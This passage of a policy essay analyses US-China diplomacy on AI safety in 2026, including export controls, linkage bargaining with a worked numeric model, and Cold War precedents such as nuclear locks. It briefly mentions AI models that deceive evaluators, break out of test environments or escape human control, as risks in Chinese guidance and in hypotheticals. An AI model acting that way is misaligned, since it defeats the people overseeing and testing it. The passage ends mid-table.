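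The choice of officials might also affect whether AI safety stays apart from other disputes. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour in July 2026 that China was thinking of sending Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's seven-man Politburo Standing Committee. They worry that this would make the first meeting political, and want senior officials and technical experts from both countries to attend. Someone as powerful as Cai might be able to protect the talks during a dispute, but he would also have more reason to bring up the issue of computer chips.

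### Whether talks without a bargain can achieve anything

McGuire and Salib both think China will accept limits on its AI only under some threat, so they would not expect much from talks without pressure. Chan (2026) gives another reason for doubt in *China is scared of AI*. Chinese companies and policymakers think AI capable of rapidly improving itself is still a long way off, so they see little reason to slow down now. Discussing best practices is unlikely to change that if they are also trying to catch up.

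Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argues that restraint makes sense for each country only if it is confident that the other is constrained too. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) wants the two governments to agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman's argument is a serious problem for Sheehan's approach. Suppose tests showed that a new American model was dangerous, and its developer had to delay it for six months. Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. American officials might know from the dialogue how China tested its own models, but they would have no promise that China would hold back a dangerous one.

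The objection is much weaker for precautions that benefit a country even if its rival does nothing. A government that learned a better way to find security flaws in its power grid would have good reason to use it. Chan finds limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale AI dangers more seriously, with cybersecurity among the risks that get special attention. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. Chinese officials may therefore want to compare methods even without an offer of chips.

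Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a bonus, but accepts that parallel action may not be enough and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that American and Soviet experts worked together on ways to verify arms control, including satellite monitoring and on-site inspections. But those techniques were useful because the two governments had limits to verify or were trying to negotiate them.

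Regular contact may still make it easier to recover from a dispute. According to Liu Yuanling of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Xie said that his team and Kerry's had held 31 video meetings and four in-person meetings in one year. Liu thought such meetings helped the two sides find common ground. Kerry and Xie were talking informally again before their presidents met in Bali. The American and Chinese officials responsible for AI had met only once when their dialogue lapsed, so they had much less to build on.

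## The Chinese case against a bargain that preserves an American lead

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development, which he said would require China's cooperation. He also urged Washington to keep restricting sales of the best chips and chipmaking equipment to China, because he thought a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the world. Together, these proposals would have required China to slow down while it was behind and still short of chips.

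Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

Guo did not say that slowing down would be wrong in itself. In late April Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, and Yi Zeng, the head of Beijing's AI safety institute, had called at the US Capitol for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI. Chinese diplomats had also floated the idea of a pause, according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026). The chip restrictions that came with Amodei's proposal were probably a major reason for Beijing's harsher tone in September.

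On the same day as Guo, Trump dismissed calls for the government to slow AI, saying that a slowdown could let China overtake the United States. If the United States won't slow down for fear of losing its lead, it is unsurprising that China also refuses while it is behind.

### Controls imposed in the name of security

Xi set out the official Chinese position at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control". In the next sentence he asked governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. He endorsed AI safety but objected to what Washington does in the name of security.

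Chinese writers see the American restrictions as a campaign that keeps expanding. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, traces this campaign to the first Trump administration's blacklisting of Huawei. The Biden administration then promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, and the second Trump administration has reportedly considered banning Chinese AI models. Li Yan directs a technology institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a foreign policy think tank in Beijing. In East View Press' *AI for Good*, Li argues that some Americans portray Chinese AI as a security threat because they could not otherwise justify blocking ordinary trade and research.

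The history of the controls gives Beijing some reason to connect AI safety with containment. According to The Cairo Review, the idea of governing AI by restricting computing power first became popular among researchers who worried about anyone misusing AI, but by 2022 American officials were applying it mainly to China. The essay opposes the controls, and other historians of the policy might give more weight to military concerns. Still, some of the same people work on both AI safety and the controls. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation at the Geneva talks on AI risk, later joined Anthropic. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Communist Party close the gap with the United States.

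A Chinese official who read that testimony could easily share the suspicion of safety talks expressed by Yuyuan Tantian, the account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Thorbecke, who reported its warning in The Korea Times, thought Chinese officials feared that Washington would use "AI safety" to justify new restrictions, as it had used "national security".

However, *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, calls the controls a containment strategy that is "proving less effective" against open-source development, because knowledge spreads more easily than hardware. If that is right, Beijing has less to complain about. But the controls may still hold China back to some extent, since a company may build a good model with few chips and still lack the chips to serve many customers or train the next one. Chan gives limited computing power as one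 reason Chinese companies think AI that rapidly improves itself is still far off.

### Limits agreed from behind

Tong Zhao, a specialist in nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior rival. Chinese officials remember the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century, in which stronger foreign powers forced China to open ports and give up territory. This has made them wary of any deal that might slow China's development or keep it in second place.

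Chinese strategists have long applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. A study of a decade of Chinese writing on the subject, summarised in War on the Rocks, found that many of them regard American arms control proposals as a trap. They think Washington wants to preserve its nuclear superiority, weaken China's deterrent and claim the moral high ground, and they have become more suspicious in recent years. Many also treat arms control as part of the political and military struggle with the United States, which supports McGuire's account of what PLA strategists believe.

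McGuire's plan is to widen the American lead until China has to negotiate. But he also claims that these strategists blame Soviet concessions for part of the Soviet Union's decline, which counts against his plan. A strategist who thought concessions had helped ruin the Soviet Union would be most reluctant to make them when his own country was falling behind.

Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of arms control, suggests that a narrower military gap would make China more willing to negotiate. In an article on the American-Soviet nuclear talks, he argues that China refuses to join American and Russian disarmament because its arsenal is smaller. He thinks some Chinese participation in arms control may become inevitable as China's military power grows, and he wants Beijing to prepare by studying how Washington and Moscow negotiated. If he is right about nuclear weapons and AI is similar, the American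 lead helps keep China from agreeing to limits.

PLA writing on cyberwarfare is less clear. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order* describes strategists who see cyber rule-making mainly as a contest between great powers. But it also finds that the PLA was interested in cyber arms control at a time when Chinese officers were increasingly aware of China's vulnerability and America's superior offensive abilities. A weaker military may therefore welcome limits if they restrict the weapons it fears.

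Whether a limit on AI would preserve the American lead depends on what it restricts. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, as McGuire estimates. If both countries stopped developing better models for a year, China would still be eight months behind when they resumed. If they instead capped models at the current American level, Chinese companies advancing at the American pace could catch up in about eight months. A rule that let each country increase its production of AI computing power by the same percentage every year would be the worst for China. On McGuire's figures for 2026, it would preserve an American advantage of about fifty to one.

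The Chinese objection is therefore strong against a pause or a proportional limit on chips, but much weaker against a common ceiling. Even under a ceiling, the United States would have more chips to run its models, so Beijing might still ask for something in return. Amodei's combination of slower development and continued chip controls is much closer to the bargain Chinese strategists fear.

### Safety cooperation without access

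Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society spoke to KPBS about American requests for help with AI safety at a time when China could not buy the best chips. "What exactly does that cooperation look like?" she asked. Access to American technology also matters for China's security. On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities on a large scale, which he considered a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. He was thinking of models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese engineers could better protect their power grid if they could use those models to find its flaws first.

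The Chinese mostly lack direct access to the most advanced American models. According to Chhabra's testimony, Anthropic has refused since September 2025 to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. In June 2026 the US government went further and demanded that Anthropic suspend all foreigners' access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline everywhere, according to *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which compares the order to Cold War tactics. Washington has a good reason for such restrictions, because a model that helps an engineer repair a flaw can also help a hacker exploit it. But the restrictions mean that American officials are asking Chinese officials to cooperate against dangers that the Chinese can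 study only from outside.

A shortage of chips may even make Chinese models less safe. The Economist suggests that Chinese companies have been lax about safety partly because they lack the time and money for testing, and tests compete with training for the same computers. But a company that received more chips might use them all to train better models.

Beijing also wants to help write the rules. In *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Ma defends every country's right to develop AI, with "equal decision-making and equal benefits". Cai has written that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment systems that the United States had designed alone. Washington could meet Cai's demand by drafting tests with Chinese experts, which would not require selling China any chips.

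The claim that China cannot cooperate while Washington denies it technology is literally false. Xi agreed to the nuclear statement in 2024 while the export controls were in force. Tsinghua University and Brookings have held fourteen rounds of Track 2 talks, according to Tsinghua's June 2026 report, and continued them as the controls became much stricter. The claim is more persuasive when cooperation would require a sacrifice from China, such as limiting development or disclosing what a Chinese model can do.

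### Chinese experts who would start now

Many Chinese experts want to begin cooperating despite these grievances. Concordia AI summarised several of their views around the Beijing summit of May 2026 in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. Concordia AI cautioned that these views were not official policy, although they help to shape the domestic debate. None of the experts it summarised made relief from export controls a condition for starting to cooperate.

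Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and preferred narrow projects. She suggested that the two countries compare how they evaluate models, rehearse AI emergencies together or in parallel, and set up a way to communicate about incidents. She considered the most pressing dangers to be those that cross borders, such as the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to groups that no government controls. She also warned that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack.

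Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes extending the human control commitment for nuclear weapons to Russia, Britain and France and working out in detail how to apply it. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two governments would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

Cai would exchange incident reports and test methods if both sides contributed. She would limit the talks to serious dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and she warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. A CICIR essay argued that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective rules. Li Yan's complaint about containment came from the same institute, so its researchers evidently do not see it as a reason to refuse talks.

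Xiao has made both arguments. In April, she warned in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026) that leading countries could use talk of security to exclude others, and use controls to consolidate their advantage. In a September article in Foreign Policy, she called sustained dialogue a strategic necessity. She saw views in the two countries converging, and noted that the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai had begun to speak publicly about human-level AI and the need for safety evaluation.

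Other Chinese scholars put competition first. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng recommends subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. About 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, are already based on Chinese originals, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Someone who shares Di's priorities would be reluctant to give up open-weight releases for an agreement on safety.

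The military is not unanimous either. Ge Jun, a PLA officer and researcher, has argued that China should pursue confidence-building measures with the United States as tensions rise, according to a summary by CSIS. He wants private communication channels and roughly equal concessions, and he would first build trust by cooperating on other subjects. His approach could include a channel for handling incidents, but probably not a limit that disadvantaged China more than it did the United States.

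### The American reply that China wants chips

McGuire thinks China sees Washington's desire for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it close the gap, according to Domino Theory. Ryan Fedasiuk, another former Biden administration official, told The Economist that China's professed worries about AI safety are "performative" and meant to make the Americans look bad. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, accuses Beijing more generally of using every tool of state power to give its own companies an advantage in technological competition.

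China's conduct in Geneva gives this view some support. Its delegates protested against export controls and proposed joint research and development on AI, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Joint research would have given Chinese scientists some of the knowledge that the controls were meant to deny them. China has also answered American restrictions by banning exports of critical minerals, so it evidently does not object to export controls on principle.

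But Fedasiuk's charge is hard to reconcile with what Chinese leaders tell their own people. Xi warned a meeting of the country's scientists on 8 July 2026 that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes as stronger than his earlier language. The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework names the risk of models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It asks developers to check safety during training, although it is guidance and not law, as The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains. Beijing would have little reason to give Chinese engineers technical guidance if it only wanted to embarrass Washington.

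Chinese leaders may still mean something different by safety. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* notes that "controllable" AI, a standard phrase in Chinese policy, can refer to political control or cybersecurity as well as to keeping humans in charge of machines. Chen's essay also warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system and ideology.

American motives are mixed too. Chow reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that former American officials value safety talks partly because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. According to The Economist, some people in China worry that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain technological secrets, and the former officials' comments give them a reason to worry.

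Chinese officials could sincerely believe that a pause would leave China permanently second, and also hope to get chips by saying so. Their sincerity matters less to Washington than whether China would limit its AI if it received what it asked for.

If Beijing turned its guidance on dangerous models into law and made Chinese companies publish their test results while the export controls remained, that would be one indication that it wanted safety for its own sake. Americans would have good reason to call such rules a bargaining tactic if Beijing enforced them only while negotiations over chips were going well.

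Washington should also look at which requests Beijing answers with a demand for chips. Demanding chips in return for a pause fits the Chinese argument, because a pause would preserve China's disadvantage, but demanding them in return for warning of a dangerous accident would not, because a warning would not slow any Chinese company. The condition China reportedly set in Geneva therefore looks like a pretext, since talking about risk would not have held China back. However, Beijing made the nuclear pledge without receiving chips, which suggests that its objection is sincere.

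American negotiators could better test whether China's complaint is sincere by offering something that addressed it without handing over chips. They could propose a common ceiling instead of a pause, or let Chinese companies rent American computers only for safety tests. If Beijing discussed the details and made counterproposals, its fear of permanent inferiority would look sincere. If it rejected every version and went back to asking for chip sales, McGuire's suspicion would look much more plausible. Refusing the rented computers would be weak evidence on its own, though, because the Americans supervising them might learn how the Chinese models worked.

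## Whether a state can withhold safety, and what a rival would pay for it

China can credibly demand chips in return for safety measures only if it would not take those measures otherwise. If Chinese leaders would keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions for their own sake, Washington has no reason to offer them anything for it. Most safety measures protect the country that adopts them, at least a little, so they are harder to bargain with than a licence to buy chips.

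### When another issue makes a deal possible

Tollison and Willett showed that two governments can both gain by trading a concession on one issue for a concession on another. Sebenius (1983) showed in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can create or widen the "zone of possible agreement", meaning the deals that every party prefers to no deal. An added issue can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let a powerful state take most of the gains. Suppose Washington and Beijing were ready to warn each other of AI accidents, and Beijing then demanded an end to American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington would refuse, and the agreement would fail even though both governments wanted it.

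*Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) uses a small model to show how linkage can break a deadlock. A president proposes policies, and Congress and a foreign government can each veto them. On a scale from 0 to 100, Congress wants 100 on two separate issues, the foreign government wants 0 on both, and the president wants 50. Current policy is at 75 on one issue and 25 on the other. Congress vetoes any cut from 75 and the foreign government vetoes any rise from 25, so nothing changes. If the president offers to move both to 50 in one package, Congress and the foreign government each lose 25 points on one issue and gain 25 on the other, and both accept.

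Both players accept the deal because Musgrave measures dissatisfaction as the straight-line distance between a policy and a player's ideal, which falls from about 79 to 71 for each. If the players added up the points on the two issues instead, each would be 100 points from its ideal both before and after the deal. Linkage therefore helps when two governments care about the issues unequally, or when each is especially unhappy about a different one. Beijing's resentment of chip controls and Washington's fear of open-weight models might meet that condition.

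Musgrave thinks stronger states more often use linkage to impose lopsided deals. Between 1969 and 1972, Nixon got Japan to restrict its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture that the United States still occupied. He had similar leverage over Taiwan, whose textiles also worried American manufacturers, but refused to use it. A government can decide not to use a bargaining chip because it values the relationship that would be put at risk more.

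A combined negotiation also takes more work. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that the pioneers of linkage theory warned about this. Officials who know how to test an AI model rarely know what a tariff is worth, and a deal that covered both would need approval from the people responsible for each.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, and only their proportions matter. Suppose China is considering a rule requiring its companies to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any that fail. The rule costs China *c* in delayed products and lost sales. It benefits China by *b*, because an epidemic could reach Chinese cities too, and it benefits the United States by *v*.

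If *b* is greater than *c*, China gains from the rule whatever Washington does. A threat from Beijing to withhold the rule would be empty, because carrying it out would hurt China.

Now let *c* be 4, *b* be 1 and *v* be 6. China would lose 3 by adopting the rule alone, so it does not adopt it. The United States would gain 6 from the rule, so it would offer a concession worth up to 6, perhaps a lower tariff. Any concession worth between 3 and 6 leaves both countries better off. This assumes that the United States loses exactly as much from the concession as China gains. There would be more room for a deal if a tariff cut cost Washington less than China gained, and less room if chip sales damaged American security by more than China gained.

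The two countries are also rivals, so each may dislike seeing the other gain. Suppose each government subtracts half of the other's net gain from its own. At a payment of 3.5, China gains 0.5 and the United States gains 2.5. After subtracting half of 2.5, China is worse off than with no deal, so it refuses. The lowest payment it would accept is 4, where its own gain of 1 exactly offsets half of the American gain of 2. Likewise, the United States would pay no more than 5. If each government subtracts all of the other's gain, the only acceptable payment is 4.5, where each gains 1.5.

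More generally, if each government subtracts *k* times the other's gain from its own, the payment must lie between (*c* − *b* + *kv*)/(1 + *k*) and (*v* + *k*(*c* − *b*))/(1 + *k*). In this example, a concern with relative gains narrows the range but eliminates it only if *k* is greater than 1. A government with such a high *k* would rather lose something itself than let its rival gain the same amount.

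Doubt about whether China will keep its promise can rule out a deal much more easily. Suppose Washington pays in advance, cannot get its payment back, and thinks China will comply with probability *p*. The rule is then worth 6*p* to the United States on average, so Washington will pay at most that much. China still needs at least 3, so no deal is possible when *p* is below 0.5.

Distrust and rivalry also make each other worse. If China accepts a concession and ignores the rule, the United States has given something up and strengthened its rival. A government that cares about relative gains counts both as losses, so it needs more confidence that the other side will comply before it concedes anything.

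| Share of the rival's gain that each side subtracts | Payments both accept if the promise is certain | Lowest *p* at which a deal is possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 6 | 0.5 |
| Half | 4 to 5 | 0.8 |
| All | 4.5 only | 1 |

Washington could instead impose the same rule on American companies in return. If the numbers were the same for both countries, each would lose 3 from its own rule and gain 6 from the other's, finishing 3 ahead. Neither would gain on the other, so rivalry would matter much less as long as both kept their word. They would still need as much trust as in the table. The numbers would rarely match, however, because a rule that delays the most capable models does more harm to the country that has them.

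### Paying for what would happen anyway

Washington does not know how much Beijing values a safety rule for its own sake. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing will adopt the rule without a concession. Offering one would then bring Washington an average benefit of only 3, which equals the smallest concession Beijing would accept if it needed one. If the chance is higher, Washington does better to wait.

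Moscow faced a similar choice over Safeguard, since it had no reason to make concessions for a limit that Congress might impose anyway. Nixon's officials therefore had to make the system look valuable to the United States. A government that wants concessions in return for AI safety has to do the reverse and make safety look less valuable to itself. If Beijing hoped for chips in return for testing its models, it would have a reason to delay tests that its own experts wanted. The delay would expose both countries to a dangerous model while they negotiated, which is a more concrete objection to bargaining over safety than the complaint that it is improper.

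A measure that is good for a country may not be good for its government. Most economists think a country usually gains by cutting its own tariffs, but governments routinely demand concessions in return for doing so, because the cuts hurt particular industries that politicians listen to. The chief executive of a Chinese AI company might likewise persuade officials that a rule was too costly, even if the rest of China would be safer with it. So *b* and *c* have to measure what the decision-makers care about.

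Rivalry can also make an apparently empty threat credible. If *b* in the example rose from 1 to 5, China would gain 1 by adopting the rule alone, and the United States would still gain 6. But if China subtracted half of the US gain from its own, it would count the rule as a loss of 2 and refuse to adopt it without payment. A country might therefore leave itself less safe to deny its rival a larger benefit.

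How likely a state is to withhold safety depends on the danger. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that the United States and China share an interest in human survival, but that their interests diverge over AI outcomes between the best and the worst, which raise questions of relative gains and the distribution of power. It would make little sense for a state to refuse a precaution against human extinction just because its rival would survive too. But many proposals concern smaller dangers, such as a cyberattack that damages one country's banks, and in those cases a government may accept some risk if its rival faces more.

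### Which measures could be sold

A state has reason to warn a rival about an incident, even for nothing in return, when silence could start a fight, as it could if a faulty drone approached the rival's ship. A threat to withhold such a warning would be hard to believe. A threat to withhold a report of a laboratory accident would be easier to believe. If a Chinese model broke out of its test environment but did no harm, a report would embarrass Beijing and might reveal what the model could do, while American developers could use it to look for the same flaw in their own systems. Beijing might want a payment for such reports, or American reports in return. But Washington would have trouble finding out about accidents that Beijing concealed, so it could pay and still receive reports of only the trivial ones.

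Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington in 2022 but kept up the climate work it wanted for itself, which fits this distinction fairly well. It withheld only the meetings Washington wanted. Talks on AI safety would be as easy to withhold, but they are worth less than a safety measure, so Beijing could not expect much in return.

For test methods, the government or company that shares the knowledge bears the disadvantages of sharing it, and the United States would benefit only if Chinese developers used what it shared. That benefit could be large, in which case Washington should give the method away, as advocates of parallel safety work recommend. Demanding something in return would defeat the purpose if it led Chinese developers to go without the method. Washington could reasonably ask for something in return when a method revealed a lot and mostly helped its recipient. The most natural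 request would be for knowledge, such as what Chinese regulators have learned from requiring companies to report incidents.

Human control of nuclear weapons is probably not worth much as a bargaining chip between Washington and Beijing, since each has good reason to fear a launch caused by its own software. The long negotiation over the 2024 statement suggests that Xi saw some disadvantage in it, but it cannot have been a large one, because he agreed without getting relief from export controls. Russia might have more to offer if a full pledge required changes to Perimeter, but nobody could easily check whether it kept that pledge. With the numbers in the example, Washington would have to think Russia more likely than not to keep the pledge for the deal to be worthwhile, even if Washington did not care about relative gains.

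A promise of human control over all military force would have a much higher *c*, especially for a military that needs its drones to keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio links, so a threat to withhold that promise would be credible. An American threat to keep developing AI for cyberattacks would also be credible, and it is the closest equivalent to Nixon's threat to build Safeguard.

Some limits on AI development are easier to bargain with than others. A developer that found its model would escape human control should stop for its own protection, and its government should make it stop, so a rival would have no reason to offer anything in return. A state could more easily trade a limit on a model that was safe in its owner's hands but dangerous in a criminal's, because the owner would lose customers while much of the benefit went abroad. China's open-weight models come close to this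 case, though the US would first have to judge whether China was about to restrict them anyway.

A general slowdown would require the largest concessions. Both governments would probably care a lot about relative gains in such a deal, so few terms would be acceptable to both, and the deal would require a lot of trust.

### Permissive action links

American officials faced similar choices over permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons that McGuire cited as an example of cooperation between enemies. Because a PAL protects its owner as well as everyone else, PALs are a good test case for whether a state can get something from a rival in return for safety.

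The United States shared the lock technology with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation. Neither the commentary nor McGuire mentions anything given in return. Washington was in a poor position to ask for a concession, because holding back the locks until Moscow made one would have left Soviet weapons aimed at American cities less secure in the meantime.

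France is a less clear case. After meeting President Georges Pompidou in February 1970, Nixon approved secret help for the French missile programme and advice on nuclear safety procedures, a broader subject than locks. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, an introduction to declassified American documents, reports that the safety advice was less controversial inside the government than the missile aid. Kissinger told Nixon that these steps would be a "political gesture to Paris" without a major change in American nuclear policy. In March 1971 he covered nuclear safety, advanced computers and missile aid in one memorandum, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, so the White House was considering all three as parts of one relationship.

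At first Washington asked for nothing directly in return. By 1973 France wanted help with a new generation of missiles, and Kissinger said that the "real quid pro quo is the basic orientation of French policy". He hoped to use the aid to keep European countries from uniting against American interests. The National Security Archive's *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (2011) reports that he planned to release information slowly, in "tid-bits", to make the French "drool" for more.

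Kissinger was bargaining mainly with missile technology. France wanted it badly, and the United States could refuse it without making itself less safe. The safety advice looks more like an easy gesture of goodwill that accompanied the valuable aid. France was also an ally. Kissinger could accept something vague in return, such as a friendlier foreign policy, because he expected to deal with the French for years and could share less information if they disappointed him. A rival would probably have to offer something more definite.

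The United States refused to share PALs with China in the early 1990s and with Pakistan later. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times report on both decisions. American officials debated helping Pakistan after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many government nuclear experts favoured this because they considered Pakistan's weapons among the most vulnerable to terrorists. But the State Department and others held that the transfer would violate American law and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Some officials also feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, the same fear that had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing them with China.

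Pakistan had its own objection, because its officials suspected that an American device might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their warheads. A Chinese company could have a similar worry about using American software to test its models. Safety technology can therefore be hard to give away, let alone sell, if the recipient thinks it could also be used against it.

None of these refusals was a bargaining tactic. Lewis's account describes no American demand that Pakistan or China failed to meet, and a higher payment would not have removed the legal problem or the fear of revealing secrets. RAND adds that American experts had worked with Soviet specialists before sharing the locks, but had no comparable history with China or Pakistan. This is a reason to start technical contact early, even if the first meetings produce little.

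In the 1990s the United States went further and paid for a former enemy's nuclear safety. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress in 1991 to support what became Cooperative Threat Reduction, a programme that helped Russia dismantle weapons. *Cooperative threat reduction*, by the nuclear security non-profit NTI, describes Russia as in a deep financial crisis at the time. Some Russians saw the money as a way to meet their arms reduction obligations and keep weapons from spreading.

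This resembles the worked example, with Russia unable to bear the cost easily and the United States paying it. But Russia was short of money for something it had already promised to do, and that some Russians wanted for their own reasons. China can afford to test its AI models. If it asked to be paid for testing them, the United States would need to ask why China had not tested them already.

### Safety methods that improve a rival's systems

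The fear that kept PALs from Pakistan applies more strongly to AI, because safety methods and performance are harder to separate. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can also make the model more useful to customers or more faithful to Communist Party ideology. A test of how well a model can attack computer networks could also help a developer train the model to attack them better.

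Knowledge can also spread less directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what happens inside a model, often to judge whether it is safe. In a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. RAND says such designs would particularly help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines the danger that joint research will advance capabilities, disclose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. It notes that testing whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons can involve national security secrets. AI help with such weapons is among the dangers that American and Chinese experts most want to discuss.

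Controlling what scientists tell each other is difficult too. During the cooperation with France, American officials considered giving "negative guidance" on warhead design, which meant telling French scientists whether their own work was going in the right direction without handing over a design, which the law prohibited. The political scientist Richard Ullman, who interviewed more than a hundred former officials, concluded that the Americans did provide this guidance. According to the Wilson Center, the people he interviewed had no confidence that anyone knew what American scientists said to French colleagues over lunch and dinner. An American AI researcher could similarly reveal a good deal just by looking surprised at a Chinese colleague's test result.

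Helping a rival make its systems safer can increase danger even if no secret leaks. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster. Some American officials thought better locks would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons closer to readiness. Similarly, a Chinese general might put an AI system in charge of more weapons once engineers had made it somewhat more reliable, and it could still fail in a crisis. In that case the benefit to the United States, *v*, could be negative, and Washington would be foolish to give up anything for the improvement.

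This objection should make Washington selective about what it shares, but it doesn't justify sharing nothing. When the Pentagon considered France's requests in 1970, it was willing to help make French missiles more reliable, but doubted that it should share a navigation system that would make them accurate enough to attack an enemy's forces. Some AI methods may allow a similar distinction. For example, an explanation of how to organise an emergency exercise would do little to improve a model. Brundage and Werner also suggest that the United States repair flaws in open-source software at scale, which would protect computers in both countries without teaching anyone how to build better AI.

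RAND considers risk management frameworks, definitions of dangerous capabilities and lessons from incident reporting safer to discuss with China than technical methods. All three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of incident reporting, so American officials could learn from China's experience with it. But governments and companies already publish much of this material, so China would have little reason to make concessions for it. Beijing would probably concede most for safety methods that also improve its models.

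Suppose that the United States sells China a test method, with the same costs and benefits as before, so that both would accept any payment between 3 and 6. If the method also improves Chinese models, and this is worth 2 to China and loses the United States an advantage worth 2, both would accept any payment between 5 and 8. A deal is still possible, but part of the payment is now for capability, and Washington has in effect relaxed its technology controls in the name of safety.

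Chinese researchers will probably discover many of these methods themselves. RAND accepts this, but argues that even a few months' delay could matter if AI progress became much faster. That argument has weakened for some tests since January 2025, because Shanghai AI Lab has built its own evaluations for extreme risks. Sharing a method that China already has gives away little, and the main benefit is that the two countries could compare results more easily.

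### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from measures that China could adopt without an agreement. If Beijing stopped companies from publishing dangerous open-weight models while American export controls stayed in place, it would show that the restriction already benefited China more than it hurt, and that Washington would have been wrong to offer concessions for it. If Chinese officials had drafted such a rule but shelved it while they waited for an American offer, a concession might be necessary, but the prospect of one would also have caused the delay.

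If China asked for computer chips in return for reporting AI accidents, the United States could also learn whether the threat to withhold reports was real by refusing and seeing whether they came anyway. Diplomats would have to record the exact offer, because the conflicting accounts of Geneva leave it unclear whether China made a demand there at all.

Researchers could also measure how much sharing a safety method improves the recipient's AI capabilities. An American company could give a new safety test to some independent teams but not others, then compare how much safer and more capable each team's models became. Sheehan's figures for a technique worth sharing were hypothetical, and measured ones would let officials decide which methods to give away, which to trade and which to keep.

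## What the 2026 US-China agreements on AI were exchanged for

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and after each meeting at least one of their governments reported an agreement on AI. The two governments were also negotiating over tariffs, aircraft orders and chip sales in those months, so either could have made concessions on trade to get what it wanted on AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handled AI in 2026, were well placed to arrange such an exchange because they also ran the trade negotiations. In Geneva in 2024, technology officials had led the American delegation and a diplomat had led the Chinese one. *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg article in Mint, describes Bessent as the lead American official on maintaining relations with China.

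| Meeting | AI | Trade and other subjects | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
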